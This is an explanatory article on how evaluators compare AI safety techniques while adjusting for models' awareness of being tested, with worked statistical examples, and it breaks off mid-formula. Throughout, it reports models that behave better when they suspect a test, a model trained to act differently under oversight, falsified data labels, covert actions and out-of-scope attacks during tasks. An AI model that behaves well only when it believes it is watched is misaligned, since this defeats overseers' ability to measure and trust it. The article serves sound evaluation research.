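# Comparing AI safety techniques by conditioning on measured evaluation awareness

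## Why safety comparisons are adjusted for evaluation awareness

Before releasing a large language model, developers test it in situations where it could do something unsafe, such as leaking data or lying about finished work, and count how often it does. Many current models can tell some of these tests from real use, and some behave better when they do. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness makes it harder to tell which of two methods makes models safer, because a method may reduce unsafe acts in tests only by making models better at recognizing tests. Evaluators have responded by conditioning on awareness. They measure it in each test run and then compare the methods separately on aware and unaware runs, only on runs without signs of awareness, or on sets of runs with equal awareness.

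### The basic comparison

A safety technique is anything a developer does to make a model behave better, such as further training, a change in the training data, or standing instructions. To compare two techniques, an evaluator applies each to a model and runs both resulting models through the same scenarios. A scenario consists of a task, a prompt and an environment, which may include simulated files, email accounts or tools. Each run through a scenario is called an episode, and evaluators run many episodes because the same model may act differently each time. A second language model, the judge, reads the record of each episode and marks whether the tested model did what the test counts as unsafe. The misbehavior rate is the share of episodes marked unsafe, and the technique with the lower rate looks safer.

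Most published comparisons are between a new model and its predecessor, which differ in many techniques at once, but the procedure is the same. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes one such comparison. An automated auditor runs about 2,400 investigations of each model, using the same set of instructions, and scores the results for traits such as deception, sabotage and cooperation with misuse.

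OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a larger example. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use of its models, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produce that turn. Another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor then graded the results for severity from 0 to 4, where level 3 means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73.

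Both models faced the same tasks, so task difficulty cannot explain the gap. But the results apply to ordinary use only if each model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

### Verbalized and silent awareness

Awareness is verbalized when a model states in its reasoning or output that it seems to be in a test. Silent awareness affects the model's behavior or internal activations (the numbers the network computes while processing text) without appearing in anything the model writes.

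A model can suspect a test because of clues other than those a test designer left by accident. While monitoring training, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 wondered whether it was being tested after it received an empty database, and again after a prompt asked it to prove a false theorem. A model can also suspect a test when there is none. OpenAI drew its coding tasks from records of employees using the models at work, and 0.76% of the original records showed signs of evaluation awareness.

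Evaluators measure awareness in three ways, and each one captures something slightly different.

- **A judge reading the reasoning.** A language model reads what the tested model wrote and scores how clearly it refers to being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a scale that runs from 0 for no awareness, through weak and explicit awareness, to 3 for a model that adapts its strategy to the test. Silent awareness escapes this measure by definition.
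- **A probe on activations.** A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations within the pairs to obtain a direction, and scored any new prompt by how far its activations lay along it. Such a score can pick up awareness that the model never states, but also any other feature that happens to separate the two kinds of prompt.
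- **Direct questioning.** The evaluator shows the model a conversation and asks whether it comes from a test or from real use. The answer reveals what the model can work out when someone asks, which may be more than had occurred to it during the task.

These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined Opus 4.6 for Anthropic alongside two earlier models. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When AISI showed the models two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator would therefore treat Opus 4.6 as the least aware of the three if they adjusted for verbalized awareness, but as the most aware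 if they relied on direct questions.

### Two ways to lower a misbehavior rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the episodes it doesn't recognize as tests, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes 10% of tests. Its measured misbehavior rate is 18%. One technique halves the misbehavior rate in unrecognized tests to 10% without changing how often the model recognizes tests, so the measured rate falls to 9%. A second technique doesn't change the model's behavior in unrecognized tests but raises recognition from 10% to 55% of tests. The measured rate is again 9%, because the model misbehaves in 20% of the remaining 45%. Although the two techniques have the same measured rate, in real use, if the model never mistakes it for a test, the model misbehaves 10% of the time with the first technique and 20% with the second.

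Real techniques probably do some of both. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (2025) describes findings from Anthropic that suggest this. The model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and it generally behaved unusually well after recognizing a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed those representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement. It also doubted that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspected that noticing a test simply made the model's ethical principles more salient. The motive matters little when comparing techniques, because good behavior that depends on noticing a test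 will be absent when the model doesn't notice one.

### The causal diagram

Causal diagrams help separate these effects. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. One arrow runs from the technique straight to behavior, which is the effect a developer hopes for. Another runs from the technique to awareness, and a third from awareness to behavior, so the technique also affects behavior by changing whether the model recognizes a test. Two more arrows run from the scenario to awareness and to behavior, because a crudely staged trap is easy to recognize as a test and may also make misbehavior more or less likely than a subtle one would.

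The scenario's effects on awareness and behavior are enough to produce a misleading correlation between the two. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that episodes in which GPT-5 said it was undergoing an alignment test contained fewer covert actions, meaning acts that conceal or distort something the user or developer would want to know. Differences between the test environments explained the overall correlation, so it does not show that awareness reduced covert actions. Such a correlation arises whenever the environments that models recognize most easily also provoke little misconduct, even if awareness has no effect on behavior within any of them.

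Evaluation awareness does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, and in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra showed the behavior being tested for, which included attacking open-source projects outside the scope of its task. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are simulated, the tests make it look more dangerous than it is.

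Adjusting for awareness is hard because awareness comes after the technique in the diagram. A medical trial can safely compare patients of the same age, since the drug doesn't change anyone's age. Comparing only patients whose pain had gone within an hour could mislead, because the drug helps determine which patients those are. The scenario is like age in that the evaluator chooses it beforehand, so running both models on the same scenarios controls for it. But awareness forms during the episode, in a model that the technique has already shaped. Excluding aware episodes may therefore remove different kinds of episode for each technique, and the remaining episodes may not be comparable.

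Earlier events in an episode can also increase evaluation awareness. Anthropic saw Opus 4.6 begin to suspect it was being tested when it was stuck on a problem and had come to believe the task was impossible. Some of the association between awareness and behavior may therefore be due to these earlier events.

### What developers and outside evaluators report

Evaluation awareness has already prevented evaluators from getting usable results. In January 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, which would ordinarily count in a model's favor, but they also found high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic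 wrote in their summary that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The same model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions in AISI's tests. The two organizations tested different snapshots in different scenarios. A rate of verbalized awareness evidently describes a model in a particular set of tests and may not carry over to another set.

Apollo reported that in a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra verbalized awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum. OpenAI reports that Apollo believes low rates of misbehavior under these conditions, and after a short testing period, do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo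 also could not have adjusted the comparison with Sol for evaluation awareness, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning and so could not measure how often Sol recognized the tests. OpenAI suggests that evaluators can treat tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored much like contaminated tests, which the model saw during training.

OpenAI has written that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioral alignment tests. In its summary for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports improvement over Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures alongside "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, that its ways of quantifying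 awareness are imperfect, and that behavioral tests may be weaker evidence as a result. The company plans to maintain lines of argument that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

A newer case is GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's new frontier model according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in it than in GPT-6 Astra, but the two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, according to system card passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. The quoted passages give no figure for the increase in awareness. If awareness improves behavior, similar scores could hide worse behavior when the newer model doesn't suspect a test. Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a sign of regression, which is plausible but depends on how awareness affects this particular model. He also says one can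 safely assume that future Astra models will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course, but an increase of unknown size is weak evidence for that prediction.

### The question behind the adjustment

OpenAI made one such adjustment when comparing Astra and Sol on the 54,218 coding tasks. Astra drew 53% fewer misbehavior flags at severity 3 than Sol, but its reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often, on 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI then restricted the comparison to tasks on which it found no such signs for either model, and Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags at severity 3.

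That makes it unlikely that verbalized awareness produced most of the gap. Silent awareness could still have contributed to it, and the restricted figure leaves out every task on which either model voiced a suspicion. A developer wants to know how the two techniques would compare on all the tasks, including those, if neither model recognized any test.

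## Stratifying, restricting and matching: what each design estimates

An evaluator who knows in which episodes each model recognized the test can use that knowledge in several ways. These designs can give different answers on the same data because each averages over a different mix of aware and unaware episodes, and so estimates a different quantity. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analyst wants to estimate the estimand. For now, this section assumes that the awareness measure makes no mistakes, although real measures do, and their mistakes add further biases.

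In a hypothetical comparison, model A is trained with technique A and model B with technique B, and each is tested in 1,000 episodes. Model A recognizes the test in 600 episodes and misbehaves in 2% of them. In the other 400, it misbehaves 20% of the time. Model B recognizes the test in 200 episodes and also misbehaves in 2% of them. In the other 800, it misbehaves 15% of the time.

### Separate rates, and why the ranking reverses

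Write s for the share of a model's episodes that are aware, r₁ for its misbehavior rate in aware episodes and r₀ for its rate in unaware ones. The raw misbehavior rate is then

raw rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀.

This gives 9.2% for model A and 12.4% for model B, so A looks safer by 3.2 percentage points. Stratifying means reporting r₁ and r₀ separately instead of combining them. Both models have a rate of 2% when aware, but model A's rate is 5 percentage points higher than model B's when unaware.

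Model A has the better raw rate because more of its episodes fall in the stratum where both models behave well. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014), a history of such methods, describes a formula that Kitagawa published in 1955. The formula splits a raw difference into a part due to the stratum rates and a part due to the mix of strata. Here, the difference in stratum rates, weighted by the average of the two mixes (40% aware), makes model A 3.0 points worse. The difference in the share of aware episodes makes it 6.2 points better, which leaves the raw advantage of 3.2 points.

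Such reversals are called Simpson's paradox. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a related case from alignment research. The study examined whether training a language model to reduce one kind of bias worsens others. The pooled results showed no such spillover, but separating them by context showed significant harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

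The pooled rates are sometimes the right ones. Simpson himself gave an example, which Keiding and Clayton retell. A baby has played with a pack of cards and dirtied the red cards and the court cards most. Sorting the pack into clean and dirty cards produces an association between color and rank that the whole pack doesn't have, so the pooled table gives the sensible answer. If the same numbers described a medical treatment, recovery and the patients' sex, the separate tables would be right, because sex comes before treatment, whereas the dirt results from the cards' color and rank. Awareness is like the dirt in that the technique helps produce it, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that B is the better technique.

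### The unaware-only rate

Restricting the comparison to unaware episodes gives r₀(A) − r₀(B), which is 20% − 15%, or 5 percentage points. The two rates describe how often each model misbehaved when it didn't recognize the test. The restriction removes 600 of model A's episodes and 200 of model B's, and A's remaining 400 may be different kinds of episodes from B's remaining 800.

Evaluators also restrict in less formal ways. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says it chose its main case studies of bad behavior from transcripts in which the model does not say it is being evaluated. This makes each case more persuasive, but it doesn't estimate how often the behavior occurs.

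OpenAI's restricted comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol covers only the tasks on which neither model showed signs of awareness, so it estimates something different from the simple unaware-only contrast. Given the two models' awareness rates, those tasks must have been about 88% to 90% of the total. The restricted comparison approximates a comparison on never-aware episodes, those in which the model would be unaware under either technique. The two would match exactly if a model that failed to recognize a task once would always fail to recognize it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) has a chapter on this approach of grouping cases by what would happen under both treatments instead of by what happened under one. In the invented example, the unaware-only rate for B covers all 800 of its unaware episodes. If the two models' episodes were paired one to one, at least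 half of those 800 would have been aware under A.

### Standardizing to a common share of awareness

An evaluator who doesn't want to discard the aware episodes can keep both strata and give them the same weights for each model. With w as the common weight on aware episodes,

standardized rate = w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₀.

Keiding and Clayton trace the method to the actuary Neison, who in 1844 objected to comparing mortality between English districts whose inhabitants differed in age. He calculated what each district's mortality figure would have been with the age distribution of London.

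The two models together have 800 aware episodes out of 2,000, so a natural choice is w = 40%. The standardized rates are 12.8% for A and 9.8% for B. The difference has shrunk from 5 points to 3 because 40% of the weight now falls on episodes where the models behave identically. In general the difference between the models is

w × [r₁(A) − r₁(B)] + (1 − w) × [r₀(A) − r₀(B)],

which in this example is (1 − w) × 5 points.

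Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figures. Model A accounts for 600 of the 800 aware episodes, or three quarters, so each of its aware episodes gets a weight of 4/3. It accounts for a third of the unaware episodes, so each of those gets a weight of 3. After weighting, 40% of Model A's episodes are aware, as in the pooled data, and weighting Model B's episodes in the same way also gives 40%. Keiding and Clayton show that this method is algebraically the same as standardizing to the pooled population.

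An evaluator could also fit a linear regression of misbehavior on technique and awareness. If the model has no term for their interaction, the regression assumes that the technique makes the same difference in both strata, and where that is false it returns a weighted average of the two differences. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025) explains that the weights are proportional to how much the treatment varies within each stratum. Here the aware stratum gets 36% of the weight and the unaware stratum 64%, so the regression puts model A 3.2 points behind. (That this equals the raw difference with the sign turned round is a coincidence.)

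### Matching episodes

Matching means choosing comparable cases before comparing outcomes. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, describes the aim as getting as close as possible to a randomized experiment by finding treated and control groups with similar characteristics. In one-to-one matching on awareness, the evaluator pairs each episode of model A with an episode of model B that has the same awareness, and drops unpaired episodes. The number of pairs in each stratum is the smaller of the two models' episode counts. In the example, this gives 200 aware pairs and 400 unaware pairs, and the rates among them are 14.0% for A and 10.7% for B.

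The result is the same as standardizing with w set to one third. That weight was not chosen deliberately but follows from how many episodes of each kind the two models happened to produce.

Two episodes with equal awareness can come from very different tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that awareness varies from prompt to prompt, so filtering on awareness also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose each model's 1,000 episodes include 500 from a crude trap scenario and 500 from a subtle one. The following split matches the totals above, with 2% misbehavior in every aware group.

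| Scenario | Model | Aware episodes | Unaware episodes | Misbehavior when unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | A | 450 | 50 | 6% |
| Crude | B | 150 | 350 | 6% |
| Subtle | A | 150 | 350 | 22% |
| Subtle | B | 50 | 450 | 22% |

Within each scenario, the two models now behave identically when unaware. Model A's overall unaware rate is higher only because 350 of its 400 unaware episodes come from the subtle trap, compared with 450 of model B's 800. If the evaluator requires paired episodes to share both scenario and awareness, matching still yields 200 aware and 400 unaware pairs, but both models have a rate of 14.0%.

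In general, each model's overall rate after matching is the average of its rates in each combination of scenario and awareness, weighted by the number of matched pairs in that combination. Matching estimates the average difference between the techniques in episodes like those that were matched.

Keiding and Clayton's history gives a real example of such a reversal. The Danish statistician Westergaard compared the 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870 with the number expected if they had died at the same rate as other men their age. National death rates gave 301 expected deaths, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But when he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors looked healthy. Westergaard advised dividing the data further until the result stopped changing. This is a good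 reason to match within scenarios in awareness tests, although matching can't help with unrecorded differences that arise during the episode.

### Matching scenarios or checkpoints

Some evaluators have only an awareness rate for each scenario or model, or trust the averages more than the individual scores. They can keep only the scenarios that both models recognize as evaluations equally often and compare raw misbehavior rates. This estimates the average difference between the techniques in those scenarios, at whatever level of awareness the two models share. Unless that level is zero, the comparison still includes aware episodes.

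Neither of the two invented scenarios would be kept, because the models' awareness rates differ in both. Model A recognizes 90% of the crude traps and model B 30%, while A recognizes 30% of the subtle traps and B 10%. An evaluator who matched on awareness alone might pair A's subtle episodes with B's crude ones, since the awareness rate is 30% in each. The misbehavior rates would be 16.0% for A and 4.8% for B, but the evaluator would be comparing the models on different tasks.

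Evaluators can also equalize awareness by choosing among checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) on OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints. Verbalized awareness was negligible through pretraining and rose substantially when the model learned from example answers. Training on preferences between answers suppressed it, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it again. An evaluator could therefore often find an earlier checkpoint of one model that matches another model's awareness. But a developer deciding whether to release the final model would then have results for a less-trained version, which may differ from it in capabilities and conduct as well as awareness.

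Models with the same average awareness rate can also differ in which tests they recognize. Suppose two other models each recognize 40% of the tests overall, and both misbehave in 2% of aware episodes, 6% of unaware episodes with crude tests and 22% of unaware episodes with subtle tests. The first model recognizes 60% of the crude tests and 20% of the subtle ones, while the second recognizes 20% of the crude tests and 60% of the subtle ones. Their raw misbehavior rates are 10.8% and 7.6%. The second model looks safer because it recognizes more of the subtle tests, on which both models misbehave most often when unaware.

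A model's behavior may also depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that awareness divides into several framings that affect behavior differently, and that a model is more likely to comply with a request when it frames the test as one of capabilities. Two models could have the same awareness rate while one mostly suspects a test of its skill and the other a test of its ethics. Matching on individual episodes doesn't remove this difference either if the score records only whether the model was aware. The paper recommends reporting how often each framing occurs.

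### Choosing the weights

The designs that pool both strata differ only in how much they weight aware episodes. The table shows the results for the original example, without dividing it into scenarios.

| Weight on aware episodes | Where the weight comes from | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unaware episodes only | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 points |
| 20% | Model B's own awareness rate | 16.4% | 12.4% | 4.0 points |
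| 33% | One-to-one matching | 14.0% | 10.7% | 3.3 points |
| 36% | Regression without interaction | – | – | 3.2 points |
| 40% | Both models pooled | 12.8% | 9.8% | 3.0 points |
| 60% | Model A's own awareness rate | 9.2% | 7.2% | 2.0 points |

Each weight corresponds to a target population, the set of situations the evaluator wants to describe. With a weight of 20%, the comparison estimates how A would have scored in this test if it had recognized as few episodes as B. With a weight of 60%, it estimates how B would have scored if it had recognized as many as A. A developer interested in ordinary use wants a weight close to the share of real work that the model mistakes for a test. Using the 0.76% from OpenAI's records of employees' use as the weight gives rates of 19.9% and 14.9%, almost the same as the unaware-only rates.

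Model B has the lower weighted misbehavior rate whenever aware episodes get less than 100% of the weight, because it matches model A on those episodes and does better on the rest. The choice of weight can change the ranking when each model does better in a different stratum. Suppose model B misbehaved in 6% of its aware episodes instead of 2%, perhaps because it is less careful in episodes it identifies as simulations. With 40% of the weight on aware episodes, B would still look safer, with a rate of 11.4% compared with 12.8% for A. With 60%, A would look safer, with a rate of 9.2% compared with 9.6% for B. The ranking changes at a weight of about 56%.

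Reweighting may not matter so much in practice. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored 15 language models on a benchmark of 57 academic subjects, using three weightings: equal, by number of questions, and with extra weight on science and mathematics. The scores changed but the ranking did not, and the leading model stayed about 10 points ahead of the next. But models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, and there is less reason to expect a similar link between behavior with and without awareness. Reports should therefore give the separate rates alongside any standardized figure, so that readers can see whether the choice of weights could matter.

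Weights taken from the data also depend on how many episodes the evaluator ran, so the estimates can change even when neither model's behavior does. If model B had run 10,000 episodes with unchanged rates, the pooled share of aware episodes would fall to 24% and the standardized difference would grow from 3.0 to 3.8 points, while the regression estimate would shrink from 3.2 to 2.3 points. The regression estimate would shrink because regression implicitly gives more weight to the effect in the smaller group, here the mix of episodes that model A produced (Słoczyński 2018, *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*).

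*Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026), which addresses a similar averaging problem, recommends fixing the weight before seeing the sample. It suggests using equal weights, the field's convention, a value from the target population, or a value relevant to the decision. For safety comparisons the last two seem best, and both will usually give awareness a small weight. Equal weights would be easy to agree on, but they would describe a model that believes half of its work is a test.

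Choosing deployment weights doesn't make the test behavior representative. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines deployment-weighted scores assuming that outcomes within each kind of case are the same in testing and in use, and that every kind of case in use also occurs in the test data. So an unaware episode in a staged office would have to resemble one in a real office.

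### When the unaware-only contrast equals the technique's effect

The question of how the two models would compare if neither recognized any test is a causal one. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) sets out the conditions for answering such questions. In its terms, awareness is a mediator, a variable through which a treatment can affect the outcome. The effect of the treatment with the mediator fixed at one value is called the controlled direct effect.

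Let Y(A, off) be 1 if an episode would end in misbehavior with technique A and awareness switched off, and 0 otherwise. The controlled direct effect is the average of Y(A, off) minus the average of Y(B, off), both taken over all episodes, including those in which the model recognized the test. We can estimate this effect from the unaware-only rates under four assumptions.

- An episode in which the model happened not to recognize the test goes as it would have gone if someone had switched recognition off.
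- The choice of technique is unrelated to how much misbehavior the scenarios provoke. Running both models on the same scenarios takes care of this.
- Among one model's episodes in the same scenario, recognition is unrelated to how the episode would have gone without it, as if a coin toss had decided the matter.
- Every scenario leaves some unaware episodes for both models.

The evaluator can then calculate the unaware-only difference in each scenario and average these differences, weighting each scenario by its share of the whole test:

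effect = sum over scenarios of (scenario's share) × [r₀(A, scenario) − r₀(B, scenario)].

In the version of the example with crude and subtle traps, this effect is zero because the models behave identically to each other on both kinds of trap. The simple difference between 20% and 15% would equal the effect only if each model were as likely to recognize one scenario as any other, because then filtering would not change the mix of scenarios.

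Whether a model recognizes an evaluation may also depend on something that happens during the episode, such as getting stuck on an impossible task. Nguyen and colleagues show how to adjust for such events if the evaluator records them. The evaluator calculates the misbehavior rate in unaware episodes with and without the event, then averages the two rates, weighting them by how common each kind of episode is among all of that model's episodes, not just the unaware ones. Recognition then only has to be as good as random among episodes with the same scenario and the same recorded events.

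The hardest of the four assumptions to accept is that awareness is as good as random given the measured variables, since the evaluator assigns the technique but not awareness. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) observes that many researchers willing to treat an exposure as random find the same assumption much less plausible for a mediator. Test data can't confirm the assumption, and it can easily fail if awareness and misconduct share an unmeasured cause. Inverse-probability weighting, regression and matching all need it for their results to count as causal effects.

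Standardizing with a common weight can also estimate a causal effect, the difference the technique would make if awareness had the same distribution in both models. Nguyen and colleagues call this a generalized direct effect. They caution that such effects are hard to match to plausible situations, because a treatment that normally changes the mediator would have to leave it unchanged. Fixing awareness at 40% for two models is artificial for this reason. Fixing it at zero is less artificial, because awareness is close to zero in real use for any model that rarely mistakes work for a test. If one technique makes such mistakes common, a developer would also need to count their consequences.

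### When one model has too few unaware episodes

Comparing the models within a stratum requires episodes from both, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. Suppose model A recognized the test in 990 of its 1,000 episodes, with the misbehavior rates unchanged. It would misbehave in 2 of the remaining 10, and one more case would raise its unaware-only rate from 20% to 30%. Inverse-probability weighting would count each of those 10 episodes 81 times.

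One-to-one matching would give 200 aware pairs and 10 unaware pairs. Because 95% of the pairs are aware, the rates would be 2.9% for A and 2.6% for B, a difference of about 0.2 points, even though the models still differ by 5 points when unaware. The matched comparison would mostly measure how the models behave when they know they are in a test.

Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, show both problems in a simulated example. As overlap worsens, the confidence intervals of the standard weighted estimate become very wide and fluctuate around the true effect, and trimming, which drops the cases without good counterparts, moves the estimate further from the effect the analyst set out to find.

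Trimming can still be worthwhile. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews four decades of attempts to recover the results of a job-training experiment from non-experimental data, and concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming is often more important than the choice of estimator. But trimming generally changes the estimand unless the effect is the same for everyone, as *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out. An evaluator who drops the scenarios that model A always recognizes should therefore report the result as applying to the remaining scenarios.

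Running more episodes helps only if the unaware ones are missing by chance. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) distinguishes such chance gaps from structural ones, which would persist even in an infinite sample. If model A fails to recognize a scenario once in a hundred runs, 10,000 more runs will supply about 100 unaware episodes. If it recognizes the scenario every time, its unaware rate on that scenario is undefined, and the evaluator needs a less recognizable scenario or some way of changing what the model believes.

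How much overlap is needed also depends on the estimand. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a judge found evaluation awareness in 6–23% of episodes for a base model and a control, but in 0–1% for a model trained to behave differently under oversight. All of these models have plenty of unaware episodes, so a comparison restricted to unaware episodes has enough data for each. Standardizing to 20% awareness would put a fifth of the weight in the last model's estimate on its aware episodes, of which it has few or none.

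## How selection biases a comparison of unaware episodes

Two models can be hard to compare on their unaware episodes even when each has plenty of them. Filtering for unaware episodes keeps those that a model failed to recognize as tests, and different techniques make models miss different tests, so the models are compared on different sets of episodes. A perfect measure of awareness wouldn't help, because it would only remove the recognized episodes more accurately.

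Training alone can change how many episodes the filter removes. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), like Bharadwaj and Kirk, found that OLMo-3 voiced awareness more often after reinforcement learning, even though every version received the same harmful requests (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*). A filter on verbalized awareness would therefore discard more of the final version's episodes. How much this distorts the comparison depends on which episodes the filter discards.

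### The covariance identity

For one technique, let Y again record whether an episode would end in misbehavior with recognition switched off, and let U be 1 if the model was in fact unaware in that episode and 0 if it was aware. The rate that a developer wants is the average of Y over all episodes, E[Y]. The unaware-only rate is the average of Y over the episodes where U is 1, which equals E[YU] / E[U], again assuming that switching recognition off changes nothing in those episodes. Subtracting one from the other gives

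unaware-only rate − all-unaware rate = E[YU] / E[U] − E[Y] = (E[YU] − E[Y] × E[U]) / E[U] = Cov(Y, U) / P(U = 1).

If the model would misbehave more often in the episodes it fails to recognize as evaluations than in the ones it recognizes, the covariance is positive and the unaware-only rate is too high. If the model tends to recognize the episodes in which it would otherwise misbehave, the covariance is negative and the rate is too low. A comparison of two techniques is off by the difference between their gaps, so the errors cancel only if the gaps are equal.

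Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived this identity for studies that keep only the problems a model answers correctly, and measured a gap of 7.4 percentage points in one model. They could measure it because they also observed the outcome in the discarded cases. An evaluator who filters on awareness can't observe Y in aware episodes, since nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had not recognized the test, so the identity explains the bias but doesn't correct it.

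It can be rewritten in a form that is easier to reason about:

gap = share aware × (misbehavior rate in unaware episodes − would-be misbehavior rate in aware episodes).

Since the difference in brackets can't exceed 100 points, the gap can't exceed the share of aware episodes. Filtered results are therefore fairly safe when few episodes are aware. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares how openly models acknowledge a hint about someone's preferences when the hint comes from the user and when it comes from a tool. A judge found evaluation awareness in 2.7% of the user transcripts and 0.9% of the tool transcripts. The difference between the two channels remained after the study excluded these transcripts, though the paper acknowledges that selection effects are still possible. If the judge's flags were accurate, selection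 could have moved the average result for either channel by at most a few points. The bound gives no such reassurance for GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's tests, where the model voiced awareness far more often.

### Blatant and subtle tests

Suppose half of a test's scenarios are blatant traps and half are subtle ones. With either technique, the model misbehaves in 30% of blatant episodes and 10% of subtle episodes when it is unaware. If neither model recognized the test, both would misbehave in 20% of episodes, so the techniques are equally good. But model A recognizes the test in 80% of blatant episodes and 20% of subtle ones, while model B recognizes it in 20% of each. With 1,000 episodes per model, keeping only the unaware ones leaves the following.

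| Model | Blatant episodes left | Misbehavior | Subtle episodes left | Misbehavior | Unaware-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 400 | 40 | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| B | 400 | 120 | 400 | 40 | 160 of 800 (20%) |

Model A's apparent 6-point advantage comes entirely from the filter, which removed most of the blatant episodes, where A would have misbehaved most. In the identity, A's covariance is 0.07 − 0.20 × 0.50 = −0.03, and dividing by 0.50, the share of episodes that are unaware, gives −0.06, or −6 points. B's covariance is zero because B recognizes both kinds of test equally often.

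Selection can also make the model that recognizes more tests look worse. In the earlier example with crude and subtle traps, the subtle traps provoked more misbehavior. Both models would have misbehaved in 14% of episodes if they had recognized none of the tests, so the unaware-only rates were 6 points too high for A and 1 point too high for B.

In real tests, models from the same developer can differ in whether they take unsanctioned actions more or less often in environments where they are more often aware of being evaluated. *Propensity Inference* (2026) placed 23 language models in 11 simulated environments and reports both unsanctioned behavior and evaluation awareness for some of them. In one environment, a judge marked Claude Opus 4.5 as aware or possibly aware in 69% of the episodes it checked, and the model took the unsanctioned action in 6%. In an environment about buying computer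 chips, the figures were 6% and 14%. For Claude Opus 4.1, they were 68% and 78% in the first environment, and 1% and 7% in the second.

As a rough calculation, suppose an evaluator ran equal numbers of episodes in these two environments, and awareness was unrelated to behavior within each. Dropping every episode marked as aware or possibly aware would raise Opus 4.5's average from 10% to 12% and lower Opus 4.1's from 43% to 24%. The difference would shrink from 32 points to 12, although neither model's behavior had changed. Most of the marks in the first environment were "unsure", so dropping only the episodes marked as aware would have a much smaller effect.

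### What stratifying by scenario removes

As with the crude and subtle traps, calculating the unaware-only rate within each kind of scenario removes the bias. Both models then have rates of 30% on blatant tests and 10% on subtle ones, which average to the correct 20%.

Pan and Pan use a standard formula that shows why this works and where it stops working. With S for the scenario,

Cov(Y, U) = Cov(E[Y | S], E[U | S]) + E[Cov(Y, U | S)].

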